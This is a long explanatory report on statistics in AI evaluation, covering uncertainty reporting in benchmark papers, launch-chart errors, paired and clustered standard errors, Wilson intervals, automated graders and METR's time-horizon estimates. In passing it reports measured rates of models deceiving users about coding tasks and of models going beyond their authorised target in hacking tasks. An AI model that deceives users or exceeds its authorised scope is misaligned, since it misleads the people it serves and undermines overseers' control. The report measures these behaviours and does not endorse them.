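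Chandrahas also tested a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 possible pairs, though all three would have been without the correction. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and had to treat them as independent. A question-by-question comparison would probably find more of the MMLU gaps significant, but most benchmarks have far fewer questions.

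### 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) counted how often researchers who introduce a benchmark use statistics to compare models. The study started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts of those papers and kept 522. In a test on 50 papers, it had kept eight of the nine relevant ones and let two irrelevant ones through. Then 29 specialists read the 522 papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models scored on it.

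One specialist coded each paper with a long questionnaire, which included an open-ended question about the statistical methods the authors had used to aggregate and compare results. The sample answers ranged from a simple mean to clustered standard deviations. A second specialist sorted the responses into a shorter list of categories, and the first checked the sorting. By this count, 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test.

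Bean and colleagues later write that only 16.0% of the papers "conducted any statistical testing", but their count could also include papers that reported error bars without running a test. The share that ran a test is therefore probably lower. The share that ran a suitable test is probably lower still, because the coders recorded which statistics a paper used but did not check whether they fit the data.

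The count could also be too low, since a coder can easily overlook error bars in a long appendix. To measure reliability, two specialists separately coded a random sample of 46 papers. They agreed on 68% of answers on average, but the published table of agreement leaves out the question about statistics. Even if the coders had missed as many papers that report uncertainty as they found, about two thirds of the benchmark papers would still report none.

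The 16% figure applies to papers that introduce benchmarks. The review leaves out papers that use an existing benchmark to argue that a new method is better, and benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

The review is mainly about construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability its makers want to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of mathematical reasoning, which several benchmarks are meant to measure. If they do, models that score well on one should also tend to score well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more weakly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities than with each other, which is discriminant validity.

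Bean and colleagues looked for signs that researchers had considered such questions. The agreement figures in the last column come from the papers that two specialists coded:

| What the paper did | Share of papers | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Defined the ability it measured | 78.2% | 54% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | 54% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% |
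| Compared models with people | 32.4% | 80% |
| Used an uncertainty estimate or a test | 16.0% | Not published |

Some of these figures are unreliable. The specialists agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined the ability, less than the roughly 66% expected by chance. They evidently had different ideas of what counts as a definition. The figure for comparisons with people is much more reliable.

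Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, only 23 papers did so. The other 119 were included because a coder judged the benchmark itself to be realistic.

The way researchers choose their questions affects both validity and statistics. The standard error of model A's 82% is calculated as if the 400 questions were drawn at random from a larger pool. Only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. The coders agreed poorly on this item too, so these shares are rough. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large ones. A confidence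 interval around that score would describe how much it might vary on other AIME questions, but it wouldn't apply to arithmetic in general.

The paper that introduced GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school maths problems, handled its statistics well. It used a large set of varied questions and reported standard deviations over several runs. But when other researchers wrote similar new questions, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. A statistical audit of the GSM8K scores would not have shown this.

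### The NeurIPS question about error bars

NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, has asked authors about error bars for years. In 2019 it required them to complete a reproducibility checklist that included an item on whether error bars were clearly defined. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that papers with more "yes" answers tended to be accepted more often, though this may be because better papers could answer "yes" to more items. It also reports that 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating a submission.

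NeurIPS developed the current checklist in 2021 with dozens of researchers and borrowed some of its wording from the earlier one (NeurIPS, 2021). Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces how the question on statistics has grown. In 2021 it was one line asking whether authors had reported error bars. In 2023 the organisers added "or other information about the statistical significance of your experiments", and by 2024 the question came with a paragraph of guidance.

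*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces that guidance. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They may use error bars of one standard error if they label them as such. They should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, a model that answers 14 of 15 questions correctly scores 93%, and the usual formula would put the top of its 95% interval at 106%. The same guidance still appears in the checklist of *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026).

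NeurIPS (2026) states in its handbook that authors must complete the checklist, and the organisers reject papers without review if they omit it. But authors don't have to answer "yes". Under the instructions in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a "no" is perfectly acceptable if the authors justify it, for example by saying that error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS also stated in its 2021 guidance that a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, has a similar rule.

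Researchers can reasonably cite expense when measuring how much a result varies would mean training a model several times. But expense is a poor excuse for omitting the standard error of a benchmark score, because calculating it for model A's 82% took one line of arithmetic and no extra runs.

Authors also assess their own papers, and they can answer "yes" even when there are exceptions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a report on an experiment at NeurIPS, includes its own completed checklist. The answer on error bars is "yes", with a note that one figure has none because there was no straightforward way to derive them. The note is candid, but anyone counting only the "yes" answers would miss the exception.

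No published study appears to have measured how often authors' checklist answers match their papers. The closest is the 2024 NeurIPS trial in which a language model checked authors' answers. A direct comparison would be fairly easy, because NeurIPS publishes completed checklists with accepted papers, and Bean and colleagues have released their coding of all 445 papers. Matching the two would show how many authors answered "yes" where a specialist found no error bars.

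Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the question is mostly bureaucracy. He points out that nobody has shown that the guidelines improve papers, and that NeurIPS has detailed rules for error bars but doesn't require authors to release their code. He also argues that for a 15-question benchmark, readers should just look at the answers, because a machine solving even one of the problems is interesting.

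He is right about claims that a model can do something at all, because one solved problem is enough to prove them. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, one complete success may matter more than the average. But researchers also use benchmarks to rank models, and a score of 80% on 15 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so a lead of one question, or 6.7 points, is very weak evidence that one model is better. His point about the lack of evidence is harder to answer. The medical trial in which clinical reviewers only received a checklist found little benefit, and no comparable trial seems to exist for a checklist that authors must complete.

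### Old models and missing settings

Some papers also leave out information unrelated to error bars. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) examined whether papers that evaluate language models test current ones and describe how they tested them. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, for papers from 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested a named language model on a practical task, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education or science. A DeepSeek language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the 4,766 that had a usable file available. The researchers coded a sample themselves to check the model's output.

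To measure how outdated the models were, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They subtracted the score of the best model in each paper from that of the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released about nine months apart. The gap between tested and available models grew by about 4 points a year.

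The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Most papers clearly don't test the best available model, but the claim that they are "a full generation behind" is much less certain.

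Vague model names cause a similar difficulty. Gringras and Salahshoor counted "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, and by their count the best model in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of the 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others just wrote "ChatGPT". When they instead matched "ChatGPT" to a model according to the date, the median gap for the whole sample fell only slightly, to 9.01 points.

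The figures on elicitation don't depend on assumed dates. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this off. Of 524 full texts on such models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, such as web search, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The full texts overrepresent medicine, so these rates may not hold for the whole sample.

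An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, summarised by Gringras and Salahshoor, found better reporting in 159 papers from leading medical journals. Of these, 96.9% named the model version and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. But only 15.1% reported on the randomness of the model's answers, close to the 16% of benchmark papers with any uncertainty estimate or test.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They counted a paper as failing on all counts if its model was at least 12 points behind, it had a gap in elicitation or its disclosure, and it both generalised to "AI" and lacked a human comparison. In fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers met all these conditions. The share rose to 36.8% when either generalising or lacking a comparison was enough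 to meet the last condition. The lower figure is easier to defend, but neither shows how many papers reached wrong conclusions, since nobody reran the tests with better models.

Recalculating a paper's statistics wouldn't reveal that its conclusion goes beyond what was tested. Suppose doctors test an old, cheap model on 200 cases, without giving it tools, and it diagnoses 90 correctly. They report 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 52%, and conclude that AI can't diagnose patients. The percentage and interval are correct, and the doctors' code reproduces both. Their mistake is applying the result to models and settings they never tested. An auditor can find this mistake only by comparing the conclusion with the model's version, the date and the settings, which is impossible if the paper omits them.

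Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist to make these comparisons possible. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of system researchers claim to describe, and whether reasoning was turned on. Reporting these three would take about two sentences.

Results published outside academic papers have gaps too. *Evaluation Cards* also collects results from leaderboards and developers' documents, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Readers can rarely make up for this by comparing sources, because only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had published results for the same pair, their scores differed by more than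 the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

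## Benchmark scores in developers' announcements

Peer reviewers can ask for error bars in a conference paper. When a company launches a model, however, it publishes the scores itself, in a blog post and often a video, and most outsiders see them only once they are public.

### The charts at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. One slide showed results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix reported problems in real software. The bars for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, although the models had scored 69.1% and 30.8%. The slide gave two scores for GPT-5, and FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that day that the bar for the lower one, 52.8%, was taller than o3's bar for 69.1%. Futurism's *Off the Charts* accused OpenAI of trying to pass off the 52.8%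 score as better than its predecessor's.

Another slide compared how often the models deceived users about coding tasks. It listed 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The error on this slide was in GPT-5's printed rate. OpenAI's revised chart puts it at 16.5%, and o3's rate is 2.9 times that, which matches the bars. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that the graphs made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. But the printed rate made GPT-5 look worse, because it was about three times the corrected one.

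Viewers could find these mistakes without access to the model by comparing each bar with its label. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the correct deception rates, 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. Anyone who had compared the slides with the system card before the livestream would have caught the error. Tech.co reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people had been "working late and were very tired". OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post but left the original video on YouTube.

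The correction also drew attention to a note in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), which states that the company ran SWE-bench on a fixed subset of 477 tasks. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI added the note after the launch, and that some observers suspected the company of dropping 23 inconvenient tasks. GPT-5's 74.9% was just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. A companion post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), lists the 23 tasks by name and explains that they did not run reliably on OpenAI's computers.

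GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would have been about 71.5% if it had failed the 23 omitted tasks, and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. The omission could therefore have decided which model came first. But a lead of 0.4 points meant little anyway, because each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

By the logic of the GRIM test, the 74.9% also can't come from a single run, because solving 357 of 477 tasks gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%. OpenAI probably averaged several runs, but its posts give only the number of tasks, not the number of runs.

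### What recent announcements report

More recent announcements still leave out much of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the company's flagship model, has 40 rows of scores for up to six models. The tables don't give the number of tasks or any measure of uncertainty. On LifeSciBench, for example, Astra leads its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 60.3% to 59.9%, and a reader can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

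According to a note below the tables, the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does to produce an answer. Choosing the best of several scores tends to select ones that are high partly by chance. If five settings were equally good and each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the five would on average be about 1.2 points too high.

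Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, gives more detail about one chart. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the results on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, are averages over five attempts per task, and names the software that ran the model. Anthropic also writes that Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on an internal chemistry benchmark and 7.7 points higher on protein tasks, but the text doesn't give the number of questions behind either figure.

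| Launch post | Number of tasks | Number of runs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, for developers (August 2025) | Given for SWE-bench | Not given | None in the score tables |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Not given in the text | Five per task for one chart | None in the text |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None in the score tables | None in the score tables | None in the score tables |

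Some developers do publish error bars. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo notes that Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Anthropic labelled some recent bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, prints a mean plus or minus an unlabelled number. Arawjo found 95% intervals only in a chart by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

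Arawjo mostly looked at charts from his social media feed, so his article can't show how common each practice is. There are exceptions, such as the labelled confidence intervals that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a virology test.

Error bars need labels because identical bars can represent very different strengths of evidence. Suppose two independent scores have equal standard errors and their error bars just touch. If each bar extends one standard error either side of the score, the scores differ by 2/√2 = 1.41 standard errors of the difference (p = .16). If the bars are 95% confidence intervals, the scores differ by 2.77 standard errors of the difference (p = .006).

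OpenAI evidently does some of these calculations. The *GPT-5 System Card* calls several changes in how often the model refused harmful requests "statistically significant", though the discussion of them doesn't name the test. It also attributes three nonsignificant declines to "natural noise". That conclusion goes too far, because a test with little statistical power can easily miss a real decline.

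Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on Andrew Gelman's blog that the company "of course" measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on "bad historical convention and laziness" and on writing for a worldwide audience, according to *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025). If he is right, an auditor would often only have to ask for numbers that already exist, though his comment was not a company statement.

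Developers also correct small mistakes after publication. Anthropic released its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and within days changed one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. A dated list of changes at the front of the document records the correction.

### Comparing two models question by question

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* contains most of the methods that a developer would need. For comparing two models that answered the same questions, he recommends working with the difference on each question. Model A got 328 of 400 questions right and model B got 316. Suppose their answers line up like this:

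| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 302 | 26 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 58 |

The models agree on 360 questions, and these don't contribute to A's lead. Each question scores +1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is (26 − 14)/400 = 0.03, the same 3-point lead as before. The variance of the scores is 40/400 − 0.03² = 0.0991, so the standard error of the lead is √(0.0991/400) = 1.57 points.

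The 95% interval for A's lead therefore runs from −0.1 to +6.1 points, or 3 plus or minus 3.1. Treating the scores as independent gave plus or minus 5.5. The interval shrinks because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. In general, the variance of the difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance measures how strongly the two models succeed and fail together. Here it is 302/400 − 0.82 × 0.79 = 0.107. To get an equally narrow interval without pairing, the developer would need about 1,265 questions.

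A's lead still isn't quite significant. The approximation gives p = .057, and McNemar's test gives about .08, the probability that 40 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14.

A reader can't make this comparison from the two percentages alone. If A had got 12 questions right that B missed, and B none that A missed, the scores would still be 82% and 79%, but p would be .0005. If A had got 84 right that B missed, and B 72 that A missed, the scores would again be the same, but p would be about .34. A developer could let readers make the comparison by publishing the number of questions that only one model got right. This would also work for secret tests, because the count reveals nothing about the questions.

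Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a paired comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The difference the developer wants to detect is δ. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true difference of δ at 80%. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. For each model, σ² is the variance from randomness in its answers, and K is the number of times the developer asks each question.

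For a 3-point difference with ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the models' answers, the formula gives the 969 questions that Miller calculates. Randomness can raise this number a lot. If the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial for each model, σ² is 1/6, and the developer would need about 3,900 questions if each model answers each question once, or about 1,700 if it answers four times.

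Comparing models A and B takes fewer questions because they agree so often. Their whole bracket is about 0.099, which gives roughly 865 questions, compared with 2,700 for an unpaired comparison. A developer planning a test can estimate the bracket from two older models, but should expect it to change if the new model solves very different questions.

### Questions that come in groups

The calculation so far assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. On reading tests with several questions per passage, the answers are correlated, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

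Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. First subtract the average score from each question's score. Add up these deviations within each passage and square each passage's total. Then sum the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions:

clustered standard error = √(Σ (total deviation of each passage)²) / n

Suppose A's 400 questions came from 100 passages with four questions each. In a passage where A gets everything right, each deviation is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The four deviations add up to 0.72, whose square is 0.52. Squaring each deviation first and then adding the squares gives 0.13. In a passage with three right answers and one wrong, the deviations mostly cancel, so the square of their sum is much smaller than the sum of their squares.

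In the worst case, A gets all four questions right on 82 passages and all four wrong on 18. The clustered standard error is then 3.84 points, exactly twice the 1.92 from the simple formula, because the 400 questions provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. If the right answers fell at random among the passages, the two formulas would give nearly the same result.

In a summary of Miller's findings, Chandrahas writes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as simple ones. If every passage has the same number of questions, the ratio can't exceed the square root of that number, so a gap this large requires more than nine questions per passage. The same method works for the difference between two models. A developer computes one model's lead over the other on each question, then adds up the deviations from the average lead within each passage.

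Deciding what counts as a group can be difficult. Sanders gives the example of one trained model answering about 150 questions, ten times each, from GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark that covers three topics. One could count the sample as 1,500 answers, 150 questions or even 3 topics. For most claims about how well this model answers such questions, 150 is the sensible choice, with the ten answers to each question treated as a group. Three topics are too few to estimate how much scores would vary across other sciences, and results from one trained model cannot show how the score would change if OpenAI trained it again.

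### Near-perfect scores on a few dozen questions

All of these intervals use the bell curve, which works badly for small tests with very high or very low scores. Suppose a model solves 42 of 43 problems, or 97.7%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from 93.2% to 102.2%, which includes impossible scores. If the model solved all 43, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still fail other problems.

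Bowyer and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. When a benchmark has few questions, this approximation can be poor, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow.

The simple 95% interval can fail badly. Suppose a model's true success rate is 97% and the test has 43 problems. The model will solve all of them about 27% of the time, and the interval will then be a single point at 100%, which misses the true rate. With the rare misses at the other end included, the interval contains the true rate only about 73% of the time.

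The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids most of this trouble. It asks which true success rates p are compatible with the observed score, and it computes the standard error from each candidate p instead of from the score itself. It includes every p for which

|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

For a score of 42 out of 43 (97.7%), the interval runs from about 88% to 99.6%. If the true rate were 88%, the standard error would be 5.0 points and the score would be just under 1.96 standard errors too high, so 88% is just inside the interval. The interval can never extend past 100%, and for a perfect score it runs from 92% to 100%. With a true rate of 97% and 43 problems, the interval contains the true rate about 96% of the time.

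In its launch post, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, gives the number of problems as 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). Solving 42 of 43 problems would give a score of 97.7%, and averaging a small number of repeated runs would not give 97.6% either.

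A test of 41 problems fits better. Solving 40 of 41 gives 97.6%, 36 of 41 gives the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and 30 of 41 gives the 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Two problems may have been missing from the test, perhaps because they are public examples. The 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't quite fit, because 34 of 41 is 82.9%, though someone could have rounded it to 83% and later added a zero. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, and readers wouldn't need to guess if OpenAI stated how many problems and runs the scores cover.

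For a model that solved 40 of 41 problems, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%. This interval estimates how often the model would solve other problems of the same kind. It doesn't cast doubt on the 40 solutions, which are remarkable whatever the model's success rate on other problems.

If each score comes from one run on the same 41 problems, with no partial credit, a reader can do a paired comparison. Astra missed only one problem, so each comparison has two possible results, depending on whether the rival solved that problem. Against Fable 5.1, the problems that only one model solved would split 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 in Astra's favour, with exact p-values of .13 and .22 respectively. Against Opus 5, they would split 10 to 0 or 11 to 1, with p below .01 either way. This is strong evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5 at such problems, but much weaker evidence that it is better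 than Fable 5.1.

Small tests also make it hard to interpret a score of zero. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases when it faced difficult or impossible hacking tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large unless the test was tiny, but readers need the number of cases to judge how rare the behaviour has become. With no failures in 50 cases, the Wilson interval extends to a failure rate of about 7%, and with none in 1,000 it extends to only about 0.4%.

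### These questions or questions like them

Whether a score needs such a wide interval depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises NIST AI 800-3, the institute's February 2026 guide to the statistics of AI evaluation. The guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions.

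For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, because no other questions matter. Only the randomness in the model's answers counts. For generalized accuracy, both count. If b is the variance between questions, w is the variance between answers to the same question, and the developer asks each of n questions K times, then

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(w/(nK))

standard error for generalized accuracy = √((b + w/K)/n)

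Suppose 60% of the variance in model A's answers comes from differences between questions, so that b = 0.089 and w = 0.059. Asking all 400 questions four times gives an interval of plus or minus 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy and plus or minus 3.2 points for generalized accuracy. The simple formula, applied to a single run, gives plus or minus 3.8 points, which is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. With only one answer per question, a developer can't separate b from w, so it can't compute the narrower interval directly.

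NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A launch post that uses the narrow interval can therefore show a clear winner on the test without good evidence that the winner is better at mathematics or programming, which is what most readers want to know. Anthropic's bars may describe benchmark accuracy, since they are labeled as reflecting sampling "within problems", and resampling the answers to each problem leaves the set of problems unchanged.

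NIST also recommends a less familiar method, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple version assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

log(P/(1−P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the chance of a right answer. A model with an ability of 1.5 would have an 82% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 38% chance on one of difficulty 2 and a 97% chance on one of difficulty −2. The method estimates the abilities and difficulties together and assumes that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. Averaging P over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy.

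NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, it gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging but narrower intervals. It also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with which questions the models got wrong. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, but their consistency differed between the tasks. They tended to get the same word problem about tables consistently right or consistently wrong, but more often gave different answers to the same logic question.

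NIST acknowledges that the method produces narrower intervals by relying on more assumptions than averaging does. The simple version assumes that a question is equally hard for every model once ability is taken into account. That assumption fails if one developer's model has seen some of the questions in training. Researchers can check some of a mixed model's assumptions, but the checks need data, and small tests provide little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a paper on small evaluations, gives the difficulty of fitting mixed models to small samples as one reason why AI evaluation needs its own tools.

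Analysts who use a mixed model also have to decide for themselves which questions count as similar. Because the model involves many choices, a developer could try several versions and publish the one with the most favourable interval. An auditor would need the scores on individual questions and the analysis code, and would want to know whether the developer had chosen the method in advance.

### Software and automated graders

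Developers can do each of these calculations with little code. Chandrahas's evalci, a free Python package, takes a table with one row per model and question. It can report paired differences with intervals and p-values, group related questions, correct for multiple comparisons and estimate how many questions a test needs. Chandrahas checked its results against established statistical software and against brute-force calculations.

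Arawjo's package, evalstats, goes further by choosing a method to suit the type and amount of data. The two researchers differ on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. evalci uses it for the interval around a paired difference. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions. With 43 right answers out of 43, for example, every new sample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. evalstats does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

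Arawjo is more worried about automated grading. Many benchmarks have open-ended answers, and developers often use a language model to grade them. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model to find factual errors in answers and had people review some of its judgements. The reviewers agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI staff looked into the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. In another case, OpenAI replaced a benchmark's standard grader because it often scored answers wrongly.

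An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for a grader's mistakes. If a grader favours long answers and model A writes longer ones, asking more questions only makes A's false lead look more certain. High agreement between the grader and people doesn't solve this. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of false positives for many measures of agreement was highest when the grader and people agreed almost perfectly.

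He recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human grades to estimate and remove an automated grader's bias. Suppose the grader passes 82% of model A's 400 answers. People then check its grades on 50 more answers, and they fail three that it passed and pass none that it failed. The grader is too lenient by an estimated 6 points, so the corrected score is 76%. Because the correction is estimated from only 50 answers, it raises the standard error from 1.9 points to about 3.9. Arawjo's version adjusts the weight given to the grader's scores so that a poor grader harms the estimate less.

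Software can't correct a comparison between models that were tested differently. In the footnotes to its GPT-6 Astra post, OpenAI discloses that the Claude scores on BenchCAD, a professional benchmark, were obtained with three modifications to the test. It also ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, using its own software, which changes two settings. A paired analysis of such results could give a narrow interval around a difference that comes partly from the set-up, and an auditor would notice this only by reading the footnotes.

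## METR's task-length estimates and their correction

METR, a Berkeley non-profit, labels the 95% intervals on its chart and publishes its data and analysis code. But its main measure is much more complicated than a benchmark score, and in March 2026 METR had to correct a mistake in the calculation.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish such tasks faster than people do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's chart of rising horizons helped build support for slowing AI development.

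### From attempts to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR sets the length of each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable times for a task, it estimates the length.

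The AI model then attempts each task several times. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts current results, gives six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of a pass, p, to the human time, t:

log(p/(1−p)) = β × (log h − log t)

When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate.

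Suppose two models each attempt four unrelated tasks eight times:

| Human time | Passes, older model | Passes, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 7 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 6 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 4 |
| **50% time horizon** | **2 hours** | **14.7 hours** |

The older model's results are symmetrical around 2 hours, the midpoint between 1 and 4 hours on a logarithmic scale, so its curve crosses 50% there. The curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon. The newer model passed exactly half its attempts at the 16-hour task, but its 50% horizon is 14.7 hours because its curve is fitted to all four tasks.

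To get an interval, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the refitted horizons as the interval. In the example, one draw might include the 1-hour task twice and omit the 4-hour task. If the passes stayed the same, the older model's horizon would fall from 2 hours to 1.8.

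Drawing whole tasks is important because attempts are clustered, meaning that repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent once task length was taken into account, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all passes or all fails. The actual share is 83%.

### The March 2026 correction

METR corrected its estimates on 3 March 2026. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, posted on 20 March, METR (2026) explains that the software had not been choosing the best-fitting h and β. It had been choosing the values that maximised

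10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the passes and fails. Subtracting β² from it, a common technique called regularisation, penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat.

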